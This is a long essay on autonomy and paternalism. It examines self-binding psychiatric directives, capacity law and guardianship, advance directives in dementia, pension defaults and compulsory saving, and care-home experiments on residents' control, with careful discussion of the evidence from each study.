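In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper preferences and values. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may also want to be rid of the craving. Roughly, a person's way of life is her own if she endorses it on reflection and nobody has manipulated that reflection. It can be a life of obedience, so even a willing slave might be autonomous on this account. Dworkin held that wanting the discipline of a monastery or an army does not by itself make someone less autonomous.

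One of Dworkin's examples is Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The sailors restrict his liberty, but Dworkin thinks they help him live as he has decided to, because Odysseus doesn't regard the desire to go to the Sirens as part of himself.

Unlike Odysseus, the slave will never be released. If he reflects again after ten years and decides that he made a mistake, he still has the capacity that Dworkin describes, but using it makes no difference to his life. The philosopher Marina Oshana objected in 1998 that such a man is not autonomous even before he changes his mind. He may be content and may have endorsed his position after careful thought, but other people control how he lives. For Oshana, autonomy requires continuing control over one's own affairs as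 well as the right attitude towards them.

One objection to this view is that it implies an obedient monk is not autonomous either, although he may have thought harder about his life than most people do. An intermediate view is that people who obey keep enough control if they can leave without too much hardship. The monk would then be autonomous as long as he could walk out and earn a living elsewhere, and the slave would stop being autonomous on the day the contract took effect. But Odysseus cannot leave the mast, so anyone who takes the intermediate view and still sides with his sailors has to say that being unable to leave for a few hours is different from being unable to leave for life.

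### Self-binding directives

A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract after the Latin name for Odysseus, is an instruction that a patient writes while well, telling clinicians to treat her in a future crisis even if she then refuses. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, explain that it suits illnesses such as bipolar disorder, in which people lose and regain mental capacity, roughly the ability to decide about treatment in line with their own values. Take a woman whose manias begin with sleepless nights and end with the loss of her savings. The directive would work like this:

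1. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist write down her early warning signs, the treatment she agrees to and how long it may last.
2. She names someone she trusts, such as her husband, who can recognise the signs and raise the alarm.
3. When the signs appear, clinicians check that the situation is the one she described and that she has lost capacity.
4. They may then admit her to hospital and treat her over her objections.

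*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, adds that she cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances she wrote it for. But she can rewrite it when she is well, which the slave can never do with his contract.

The Netherlands is one of the few legal systems that provide for all of this. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, a Dutch judge can ordinarily authorise compulsory care only if the patient has a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and only as a last resort. A self-binding directive lets patients set their own threshold. But Scholten and colleagues point out that the legal procedure can take more than four weeks, by which time a manic episode may already have caused harm. A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that Dutch law has regulated these documents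 since 2008 but that very few people have completed one.

German law makes advance refusals binding, but still applies the ordinary criteria for compulsory treatment to anyone who now objects. England and Wales have no specific provision, but a patient can ask in writing to be assessed when certain symptoms appear, and the two doctors and the social worker who decide on admission can take this request into account.

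The *Mental Health Act 2025* requires NHS bodies in England and Wales to tell patients about "advance choice documents", and to help patients write one where they consider it appropriate. In these documents people can state their decisions, wishes or feelings about admission and treatment in case they lose capacity. The section that creates them does not oblige a doctor to admit someone who asked in advance to be admitted. The Act became law on 18 December 2025 (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026), but this section did not take effect at once. Camden Council expects no substantial changes before 2027 (*Mental Health Act 2025*). *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one London NHS trust started early.

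Many patients seem to want something stronger. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against. The researchers then studied the reasons 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. One respondent, who already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

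Sixty-five people in the group opposed the idea, and 26 of them said that what a person thinks in a crisis is still valid. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and suspected that any psychiatrist would press for hospital treatment anyway. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

We cannot estimate from the survey how many people with bipolar disorder would want a directive, because only 5.6% of the 20,134 people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to respond. The question also began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But support also came from people who had experienced compulsion. About 36% of supporters reported at least one involuntary detention, compared with 25% of opponents.

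Timing is the main difficulty. Treatment may help most early on, when the woman is sleeping badly but can still weigh a decision. If clinicians wait until she has clearly lost capacity, her savings may already be gone. If they act sooner, they overrule a competent adult because of something she said last year, which is closer to enforcing a slavery contract for a fortnight. Most of Gergel and colleagues' respondents seemed to assume a definite switch between thinking well and thinking badly. That switch may be less obvious to other people, since patients and professionals in all three countries that Scholten and colleagues compared saw assessing capacity as a problem.

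### Trials of advance statements

Researchers have run trials of milder documents, in which a patient records her preferences for a crisis without necessarily asking anyone to overrule her. They usually measure success by how many patients are later involuntarily hospitalized.

An early English trial tested "joint crisis plans", which patients and their clinicians agree on together. Over 15 months, 13% of patients with a plan had compulsory treatment or detention, against 27% of those without. A larger trial did not repeat this result. Barrett, Waheed and colleagues (2013), in *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment*, followed 569 people with a history of psychosis for 18 months and found compulsory admissions among 18% of those offered a plan and 20% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. *Advance decision-making in mental health*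 suggests that clinicians took the plans seriously in the first trial, where most local teams knew the nurse who ran the meetings, and showed much less interest in the second. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. A health service that adopted the plans everywhere would probably resemble the second trial more than the first.

For *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (2022), Tinland, Loubière and colleagues recruited 394 people in France with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related illness who had been hospitalized involuntarily in the previous year. Half could write an advance directive with a peer worker, someone who had been a psychiatric patient and was trained to support others. Over the next year, 27% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group.

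It is less clear that the directives themselves made the difference. Only 29 of the 196 people in the first group used one in a crisis, and clinicians followed 22 of these. The gap in compulsory admissions between the groups was about 25 people, so those 22 directives could not explain all of it even if each had prevented one. Support from the peer worker may have mattered more. Total admissions also differed little between the groups. All 79 people admitted in the control group were compelled at least once, while 17 of the 70 admitted in the first group only went in voluntarily. Some patients may therefore have agreed to an admission they would otherwise have resisted.

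*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses of trials in which advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 25% and 23%. These figures are encouraging for advance statements in general, but they are little help in judging self-binding directives. A woman who writes one asks for compulsory admission under certain conditions, so such admissions might rise if the directive works as she intended. A better test would be whether she is glad of it when she recovers.

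### Guardianship

Many people who lose capacity never left instructions, and some never had the capacity to write any. In England and Wales the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions on their behalf. It presumes that an adult has capacity, requires others to help her decide before they give up on her, and does not treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity. Someone lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of these things:

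- understand the relevant information;
- retain it, if only for a short time;
- use or weigh it in deciding;
- communicate her decision.

Whoever then decides for her must act in her best interests. The Act gives a checklist for this but does not define the term, as the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* acknowledge. The decision-maker must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. He must also involve her as far as possible and, where practicable, consult her carers and anyone she has named. The checklist does not rank these considerations.

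People can choose their decision-maker beforehand by granting a lasting power of attorney. This is a form of delegation, and the person can revoke it while she has the capacity to do so. But the attorney can make decisions about her health and welfare only once she lacks the capacity to make them, or the attorney reasonably believes that she does. The power therefore tends to begin at about the time she loses the ability to revoke it.

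The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention of the same name, rejects much of this system. Its *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets Article 12 of the convention, on equality before the law. The committee argues that everyone has legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights, simply by being human, and that poor decision-making skills are no reason to remove it. It also argues that capacity tests discriminate against disabled people, rest on the claim that the inner workings of the mind can be measured, and take a basic right from anyone who fails them.

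The committee wants states to help people make their own decisions and to stop letting others decide for them. A woman with an intellectual disability might choose a friend to explain a tenancy agreement to her, or ask her bank for simpler documents. The decision would then follow her will and preferences. If significant efforts fail to establish these, others must act on the "best interpretation" of them rather than on her supposed best interests.

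The two standards sometimes lead to the same decision. In 2015 an English hospital asked for permission to amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness. Without the operation, he would soon die. The judge, Peter Jackson, found that the man lacked capacity, but visited him in hospital and learned how much he valued his independence and how firmly he opposed the operation. Jackson ruled that amputation against the man's wishes was not in his best interests. Another judge could have used the same checklist and authorised the surgery, an outcome the committee's standard is meant to rule out.

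This flexibility is also the chief objection to the best interests standard. If the law does not define what is good for someone, the decision-maker can apply their own idea of a good life. One guardian might let an old man go on smoking because he enjoys it, while another stops him to protect his lungs, and each could claim to be acting in his interests. The assessor's values can also affect the capacity test. An assessor who finds a decision bizarre may conclude that the person has failed to "weigh" the information, even though the Act permits unwise decisions.

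The committee's standard also has difficulties. Somebody has to interpret the will of a man in a coma, or of a woman who has never been able to communicate, and this looks very much like deciding for them. A person's will can also conflict with her preferences. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has argued that her will consists of her lasting commitments, whereas her preferences are what she wants at the moment. Someone with severe anorexia may have a lasting wish to live but refuse to eat, and her supporters cannot act on both.

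The same conflict arises over self-binding directives. The committee says that disabled people have a right to plan ahead, and that the person should decide when her directive takes effect, without any test of capacity. But it also wants to abolish laws that permit forced treatment. If a woman asks in advance to be detained when she is manic, then fights off the nurses when they try, her will and her preference conflict. Gergel and colleagues argue that the views of the patients they surveyed, most of whom accepted that illness impaired their decisions, challenge the committee's claim that involuntary treatment always violates human rights. Their argument is strong for patients who ask for such treatment, but it doesn't support imposing it on the 10% who said no.

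Best interests remained the legal standard in England and Wales in 2026. Britain has ratified the Convention, but the committee's interpretation of it does not bind British courts. The committee has not softened its position, and in 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and every other form of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). Some countries have gone a long way toward abolishing these arrangements, including Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019.

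### Margo

Ronald Dworkin discussed the hardest version of this conflict in *Life's Dominion* (1993). In 1991, a medical student named Andrew Firlik had written about Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She said she was reading mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump at random from day to day. She loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and she repeatedly painted the same picture of pastel shapes. Firlik called her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she ever became demented. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

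Dworkin would respect the refusal. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things, from critical interests, which are interests in having a life that is good as a whole by one's own convictions. Antibiotics would serve Margo's experiential interests. But only the earlier Margo could judge her life as a whole, and she thought years of dementia would spoil it. In Dworkin's view, autonomy deserves respect because it allows people to shape their lives according to their own values. Margo can no longer do that, so she cannot overrule her earlier decision.

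The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives the document too much authority. Many people take life as it comes and have no settled view of how their story should end. People who sign directives often know little about dementia, and may expect to be much more miserable than Margo is. Margo can no longer learn more and change her mind, as a competent patient could. Dresser also doubted whether someone who shares so few memories and concerns with her earlier self is clearly the same person. If she is not, the document lets one woman refuse another's treatment. Even if she is, Dresser thought, the state should protect the patient who exists now and enjoys her life.

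In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's assumption that people like Margo have no critical interests left. She argued that a person can value something without being able to survey her whole life. Someone who values a thing, rather than merely wanting it, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. One man with Alzheimer's disease dismissed the games at his day centre as filler but took great pride in helping with a research project. He still had values of his own, though he needed others to work out how he could act on them. Jaworska concluded that carers should follow such values even where they differ from the person's earlier ones. Her argument would protect Margo if she values painting in this way. If she merely enjoys it, as she enjoys the sandwiches, the argument doesn't challenge Dworkin's view.

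A hedonist would give Margo the antibiotics if she was likely to stay happy. Desire theorists have to decide whether a wish she held for decades and has since forgotten counts for more than the simple things she wants now, such as another sandwich. If wellbeing depends on informed desires, her earlier wish seems to count for more, although she had no experience of the life she was refusing.

The comparison with bipolar disorder supports Dresser's view. The woman who asked for compulsory treatment will recover and can then say whether the doctors were right to overrule her. Neither the earlier Margo nor the later one will ever be able to judge the other's decision with full understanding. If the doctors follow the document, they also end the life of the only Margo who can still enjoy anything, whereas the manic woman loses some weeks of liberty.

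English law is closer to Dworkin's view. A refusal of life-saving treatment binds doctors if it is written, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even when life is at risk. It stops being binding if the patient has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, but enjoying simple pleasures may not count. Swiss law leaves more room for doubt. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors there must generally follow an advance directive, but one of the exceptions is when they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. A Swiss doctor might be able to use this exception to treat Margo. But if she had refused treatment knowing that she might be happy with dementia, her happiness would be weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

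## Pension defaults and compulsory saving: steering people for their own good

Courts and doctors usually overrule adults only after finding that they cannot decide for themselves. But employers and governments steer the savings of millions of competent adults, because many of them want a comfortable old age and save too little for it. In the United States, a common workplace pension is the 401(k), an account into which an employee puts part of her wages and her employer often adds more. Traditionally, she had to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, her employer signs her up unless she opts out.

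### What automatic enrolment does

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that introduced automatic enrolment in April 1998. New employees paid 3% of their wages into a low-risk money market fund unless they chose otherwise. People hired in the previous year could join the same plan but had to sign up. By the middle of 1999, 86% of the new employees were in the plan, compared with 49% of the earlier group, even though the earlier group had had longer to join.

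Most of the new members also kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, although few people hired earlier had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. The economics website Econlib quotes their warning that, after a few years, total savings might be lower than under a plan that required people to choose. For example, someone who would have chosen to save 6% may stay at the default 3%.

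Employees who have to sign up for a pension plan often do so eventually. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the NBER, an American economic research organisation, charts participation among employees hired before automatic enrolment began. About 25% were in the plan after one month, 55% after two and 80% after twenty. A study that covers only the first year will therefore overstate the default's effect.

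In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of the effect of automatic pension policies on saving remained after several years. They studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated the savings each person would have left after leaving the firm, assuming a steady 5% annual return and the cash withdrawals typical of leavers with an account of that size. They then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same amount.

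Based on first-year contributions, and assuming that 85% of employees would accept the yearly increases, the policies appeared to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income. The full calculation put the average increase at 0.6%. Employees who had to sign up narrowed the gap by raising their contributions faster. At the firms with automatic increases, only 40% of those still employed accepted the first one. Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

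Nine firms is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who change jobs find the same kind of plan and behave the same way in it. But Choi and colleagues cite similar withdrawals among more than two million savers, 40% of whom cashed out everything when they left a job. Whether the leavers made a mistake is less clear, because someone who has just lost her job may need the money for rent, and the researchers measured savings rather than wellbeing.

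### Taking away the way out

Employees keep the final decision under an opt-out default, but not under compulsory saving. In the United States, the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically but lets them opt out. In Australia, employers must pay into a pension for nearly every employee, who generally can't choose to take the money as wages instead.

People undo some compulsory saving too. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that people offset 30% of any increase in compulsory saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. The other 70% still adds to their savings, and a government can stop them from withdrawing the money when they change jobs. Compulsion therefore probably increases savings more than a default does.

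Pension defaults and compulsory saving also apply to people whom saving doesn't suit. A man with credit card debt at 25% interest would do better to pay it off, and a woman with a terminal illness may not live to retire. Under a default, both can opt out if they notice that they have been enrolled.

An essay in the libertarian magazine Cato Unbound warns that small steps could lead from default pension enrolment to compulsory enrolment. Smoking bans began on aeroplanes and spread to bars and restaurants, and removing the right to opt out might likewise come to look like a reasonable compromise. This is possible, but the two policies need different justifications, since a person can support the default precisely because it lets people leave.

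### "As judged by themselves"

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler gave the best-known justification for such defaults in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). They imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food to make them better off, arrange it at random, try to make them obese, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. The last option, which sounds the most respectful, is hard to carry out if what they choose depends on the arrangement.

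Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the cafeteria director should put the fruit before the desserts. This is paternalistic because she is trying to improve her customers' lives, and libertarian because anyone can walk past the fruit and take a cake. Their later book *Nudge* (2008) gave such measures their name. By its definition, quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), a nudge changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or greatly changing anyone's financial incentives, and must be easy and cheap to avoid.

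An employer could avoid setting a default by making every new employee tick yes or no. Sunstein and Thaler reply that this is itself coercive, since some people would rather not choose. They are right that employers and cafeterias must choose some initial arrangement, but their conclusion that paternalism is unavoidable doesn't follow. A cafeteria director who arranged the food at random, or for profit, would influence her customers without aiming at their good. Cato Unbound objects that calling paternalism inevitable is a way of framing the choice.

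In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein wrote that the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Be Happy* describes the same idea in behavioural policy generally, where citizens, not the state, are supposed to define what counts as better. Policy would then not depend on the planner's own theory of wellbeing. This approach works well for people who know what they want. For example, a smoker who has tried to quit four times may be glad when shops hide the cigarettes.

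It is less helpful when people have no settled view. Sunstein and Thaler report that patients are far more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than if they hear that 10% are dead. The wording affects doctors too. It is unclear which answer expresses the patient's own judgement. Sunstein and Thaler admit that if the order of the dishes strongly affects what customers take, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist".

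Asking people later may not settle the question. Suppose one firm enrols its staff at 3% and another at 10%, and after five years both groups say their rate is about right. Both defaults pass, so an employer can't use the test to choose between them. If the employees took the default as advice, they may be repeating their employer's opinion. Citizens of Huxley's World State also judge themselves well off, but they can't read the forbidden books. An employee can look up pensions and change her rate whenever she likes, though most of the employees in Madrian and Shea's study hadn't changed theirs.

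Sunstein and Thaler also judge people's decisions against those they would make with complete information, unlimited mental abilities and no lack of willpower. The economist Robert Sugden has objected that nobody has explained how to discover these "true" preferences. A thirty-year-old who spends her spare money on her children's swimming lessons may be short-sighted, or she may care more about the lessons than about retiring early, and a planner must decide which it is before trying to correct her.

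One practical way to judge a default is to compare it with what people do when nobody has chosen for them. Automatic enrolment passes this test, since about 80% of the employees in the NBER chart joined on their own within twenty months. The default contribution rate of 3%, invested in a money market fund, fails it. An employer could instead set the default at the rate most employees pick for themselves. Sunstein and Thaler want planners to go further, because people who choose for themselves may also choose badly.

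### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, the American philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) drew a more drastic conclusion from much the same psychology. She would ban cigarettes, make restaurants serve smaller portions, control how much debt people can take on and increase compulsory saving. She objects to nudges because they manipulate people, which fails to respect their ability to reason, and still leave them free to smoke or save nothing.

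Conly imagines sitting beside a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. He doesn't believe her warning, so she grabs his arm. Overriding his choice helps him get what he wanted, which was a safe drink. She argues that many everyday choices are similar. Most smokers wish they had never started, and most people who save nothing don't want to be poor at seventy. They choose bad means to their own ends, and years of public education have not changed this.

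This makes Conly a hard paternalist about means but not about ends. Conly (2018), in *Moral Paternalism*, prefers a subjective theory of welfare, on which a person's own goals and values determine what makes her better off. Conly cannot see why anybody collects licence plates, but if someone does, she would leave him to it. For a law to be justified, she says, it must meet four conditions:

- The activity it prevents must really conflict with people's own long-term ends.
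- The law must work, both in stopping the activity and in achieving the purpose behind it. A ban on cupcakes would be pointless if everyone switched to layer cake.
- Its benefits must be greater than its costs, including the distress of being controlled.
- It must be the most efficient way of getting the result. Sometimes that will be a gentler measure, but Conly thinks people may prefer a simple ban to constant nagging.

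New York City's 2008 ban on added trans fats in restaurants is one of Conly's easiest cases. These fats greatly increase the risk of heart disease, and nobody has a particular taste for them. The city had first asked restaurants to stop using them, with no effect. After the ban, the share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to less than 2%. She thought it was too early to be sure how much heart disease the ban had prevented.

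Compulsory saving is a harder case because an employee who must save another 5% of her wages has to do without something, while a customer whose pastry contains a different fat loses nothing. The law fails the first condition for the woman with a terminal illness. Parliament could exempt her, and then perhaps the man with the credit card debt, but if it exempted everyone with a good reason to spend now, compulsory saving would again become something like an opt-out scheme.

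Reviewing Conly's *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one critic doubts that means and ends can be separated so easily. Some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and some athletes risk their health to win. Officials who assume that these people have chosen the wrong means may be overruling their ends. The reviewer also thinks Conly treats liberty as just one of many things people want, which a state can trade for health or money. On his reading of Mill, running one's own life is central to a person's worth, and the right response to such a value may be to honour it even when restricting it would produce more of something else.

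In *Moral Paternalism*, Conly extends her argument beyond health and money to moral goals, which people also fail to meet. They care about hungry children but give little, partly because a photograph moves them more than a statistic. She argues that if paternalism is justified where people fail to save, it should be justified here too. By the same reasoning, a state could deduct charitable donations from the wages of people who sincerely want to give more. Many supporters of compulsory pensions would probably object. They may think that a gift has to be voluntary, or support compulsory pensions for another reason, such as sparing taxpayers the cost of other people's poverty.

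### Who knows enough to interfere?

Mill held that each person cares most about her own wellbeing and knows her own feelings and circumstances best. According to *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, he also feared that others would be wrong about what was good for her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Mill never claimed people were always the best judges of their own interests, though he may have assumed they were best at choosing the means to their ends.

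Sunstein and Thaler call it "obviously false" that people nearly always choose better for themselves than others would. A chess novice knows his own feelings better than anyone, but would play better with a few hints from an expert. Conly makes a similar reply to Mill. A smoker may know exactly how much he enjoys a cigarette and still misjudge what smoking will do to the rest of his life.

Unlike chess players, who all want to win, savers want different things. An employee may know, as her employer does not, that she is about to inherit a house or that her brother will soon need help with his rent. Mill's point is therefore a good objection to making everyone save at the same rate. It is a much weaker objection to a default, because the employee can act on what she knows by opting out, and it counts for very little against a ban on trans fats.

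The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argued in 2009 that planners who want to correct people's mistakes must know what people really want, how large the mistakes are, how far people already correct for them, how one mistake offsets another, and how all this differs from person to person. The history of automatic enrolment partly supports their argument. Choi and colleagues published their estimate more than twenty years after Madrian and Shea's study, by which time several countries had adopted the policy nationally. Choi and colleagues also cite evidence that people offset about 20% of the extra pension savings with unsecured debt.

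A planner can answer that he only needs to find a policy better than the present one, not the best one. Leaving people out of a pension until they fill in a form is also a policy, and employers didn't base it on a study of what employees wanted. He can try a new rule on a few firms and change it if it goes wrong. This answer is more convincing for defaults than for compulsion because, as Sunstein and Thaler say, people who can reject a plan have some protection against confused or badly motivated planners.

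### Is it an insult?

The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong object to paternalism even when it makes people better off. In Shiffrin's view, a paternalist substitutes his judgement for another person's on a matter that is hers to decide, because he thinks his is better. In Quong's view, the paternalist treats her as unable to look after her own interests, and so fails to treat her as an equal citizen.

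Conly replies that an accurate estimate of someone's abilities is not disrespectful. She adds that coercive laws show respect for the value of people's lives by helping them achieve their goals. She can also point out that everyone, herself included, makes the errors she describes, so a law that makes everyone save doesn't rank one citizen below another. This is a good answer to Quong, at least where the law also applies to legislators. It would be less convincing if the law applied only to people on low wages.

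It doesn't fully answer Shiffrin. A man may be right that his sister furnishes her house badly, and she may even agree, but he would still wrong her if he let himself in and changed the curtains. His low opinion of her taste is probably not what she resents, since she has heard it before. *Paternalistic persuasion* makes a similar point about a doctor who operates on a patient against his will. The doctor has interfered with the patient's autonomy, and would have done so even if he thought highly of him, so the insult is arguably not the main wrong.

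Paternalism looks more like an insult when it involves punishment. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that when a court fines a motorcyclist for riding without a helmet, it condemns him for being imprudent, although he has wronged nobody. Conly would rather punish cigarette manufacturers than smokers. The reviewer answers that the state would then be jailing people for selling customers something they wanted, because it considers those customers poor at making decisions. Compulsory saving largely avoids this problem for employees, because the money comes out of their wages before they can misspend it.

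### A planner who knew everything

A planner with complete knowledge of every employee's circumstances, feelings and prospects could set a different savings rate for each person and change it every month. Mill's claim that each employee knows her own circumstances best would no longer give her a reason to decide for herself. Rizzo and Whitman's objection would disappear too, except where an employee has no view about saving 3% or 10% until a default gives her one. In that case there is no preference for the planner to discover. He could predict that she would be content with either rate, but to choose between them he would need some other standard, such as her pleasure or a list of things that are good for people.

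If a planner were right about everyone, Shiffrin's objection would remain, because it concerns whose decision it is, not who would decide better. Quong's would lose some of its force, because the planner would not be treating anyone as less capable than her neighbours and might not be a fellow citizen at all. An adult could still resent the planner managing her affairs as if she were a child, even if she admitted that her judgment was like a child's compared with his.

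Conly wants an elected government to make paternalistic laws. She argues that no group has the right to rule the rest on the grounds that they reason badly, because everybody does. This argument fails if one planner reasons perfectly. Under her four conditions, the planner could then override people's choices whenever that was the most efficient way to achieve their ends. One of the few drawbacks the planner would still have to weigh is how much people minded being overridden.

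## Care homes and hospital wards: what losing choice does to wellbeing

How much people mind others deciding for them, and whether it harms them, are partly empirical questions. Care homes are a good place to look for answers because staff often decide when residents get up, when they eat and how they spend the afternoon.

### The houseplant experiment

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known experiment on this question at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they suggested that old people in institutions are frail partly because they have almost nothing to decide, so some might recover if they had more to decide. Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents, 47 people on the fourth and 44 on the second, and chose at random which floor's residents would get more responsibility.

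The home's administrator then held a meeting on each floor. The administrator told fourth-floor residents that they had more influence over their lives than they realised. They should decide how to arrange their furniture and spend their time, the administrator said, and should say what they wanted changed. They could pick a small plant to look after. The home would show a film on two nights the following week, and they should choose which night to go, if at all.

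On the second floor, the administrator said that the staff wanted residents to be happy and felt responsible for making the home pleasant. A nurse handed out the plants and explained that the nurses would water them. The staff would tell residents later which night they would see the film. Both floors got a talk, a plant and a film, but only the fourth-floor residents got to make the decisions.

Langer and Rodin questioned residents a week before the talks and again three weeks after. According to the World Database of Happiness, average happiness on the fourth floor rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on a scale up to 8, while on the second floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84. Only 45 people, about half of the residents, gave these ratings. The nurses, who did not know the purpose of the study, also rated how alert, sociable and active people were. When Langer and Rodin combined the ratings, 93% of the fourth-floor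 group had improved, compared with 21% of the second-floor group. Ten people on the fourth floor and one on the second entered a competition to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

These are large differences for such a small change, but they do not show that choice helped. The administrator had also told residents on the second floor, in effect, that other people would take care of everything, which may have made them more passive than before. A later study in Ohio divided residents into three groups. One received a bird feeder to look after and a talk about making their own decisions, another received a talk about the staff's responsibility for their happiness, and the third was a control. But the study had only 40 participants, according to the World Database of Happiness, too few to tell with any confidence whether the first message helped or the second did harm.

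### The deaths and the correction

Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months. In *Long-Term Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention with the Institutionalized Aged* (1977), they reported that nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents as happier and more active, and that 7 of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second. They gave a test statistic of 3.14 for the difference in deaths, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance.

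They had miscalculated. A correction published the following year reduced the figure to about 1.74 and called the result "only marginally significant". Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, noted that a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and doubted that the journal would have published such a result. He ran a more common test on the same deaths, and the result was not significant either.

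If three of the people who died on the second floor had lived on the fourth instead, the death rates would have been almost equal. Hall concludes in *Hotels and houseplants* that the talks and plants had no true effect on mortality, but 20 deaths are too few to distinguish no effect from a large benefit. By the usual calculation, the figures are compatible with a death rate on the fourth floor anywhere from slightly higher than on the second to about 30 percentage points lower.

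The original claim has persisted despite the correction. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) repeated that the residents with more control had lived longer. The clinical psychologist James Coyne later found that scholarly works had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*, in the trade publication McKnight's.

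### Two floors are a very small sample

Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors so that neighbours would not compare what they had been told. This was sensible, but any other difference between the floors could also explain the results. Hall suggests better nurses, more sunlight, or fitter residents upstairs. The fourth floor was slightly happier even before the talks. Comparing each floor with its own earlier ratings accounts for differences that stay constant, but not for changes during the study, such as a popular nurse leaving or a stomach bug spreading on one floor. The usual statistics treat the 91 residents as separate tests of the idea, although only two floors were assigned.

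Researchers can reduce this problem by using many units. For example, *An intervention targeting fundamental values among caregivers at residential facilities* (Roos, Silén and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned units at 12 Swedish facilities, though it tested a programme for carers rather than extra decisions for residents.

Even a perfect comparison of the two floors would not have shown what helped, because the fourth-floor residents got encouragement, a choice of film night and a plant to look after. Coyne suggested that caring for a plant might help by making people more active. Larger reforms are hard to interpret for the same reason. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* cites a home that made its layout and routines more homelike. Residents then had fewer adverse health events, but a nicer building might have had that effect without more choice.

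One can reasonably infer that some residents became livelier and happier for a few weeks when staff gave them small responsibilities and told them that their decisions counted. This is a reason to let people water their own plants, which costs almost nothing, but it is a poor basis for telling anyone that giving up decisions shortens life.

### Controlling a visit and knowing when it will happen

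That same year, Richard Schulz published a better-controlled experiment, *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976). He assigned 40 residents of a retirement home individually to four groups, and students visited three of the groups for about two months. People in the first group decided how often their visitor came and how long the visits lasted. The second group got the same number of visits, of the same length, and knew in advance when they would happen, but had no say in them. The third group also got the same number and length of visits, but the students came unannounced. The fourth group got no visits from students.

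In Schulz's study, people who controlled their visits did better on measures of health, mood and activity than those who got surprise visits or none. But people who only knew when to expect their visitor did about as well as those with control. With ten people in each group, Schulz could have missed a moderate difference between these two groups. Still, his results suggest that some of the apparent benefit of choosing comes from being able to plan and look forward to things. If so, a care home might do its residents little harm by fixing visiting hours, provided it kept to them.

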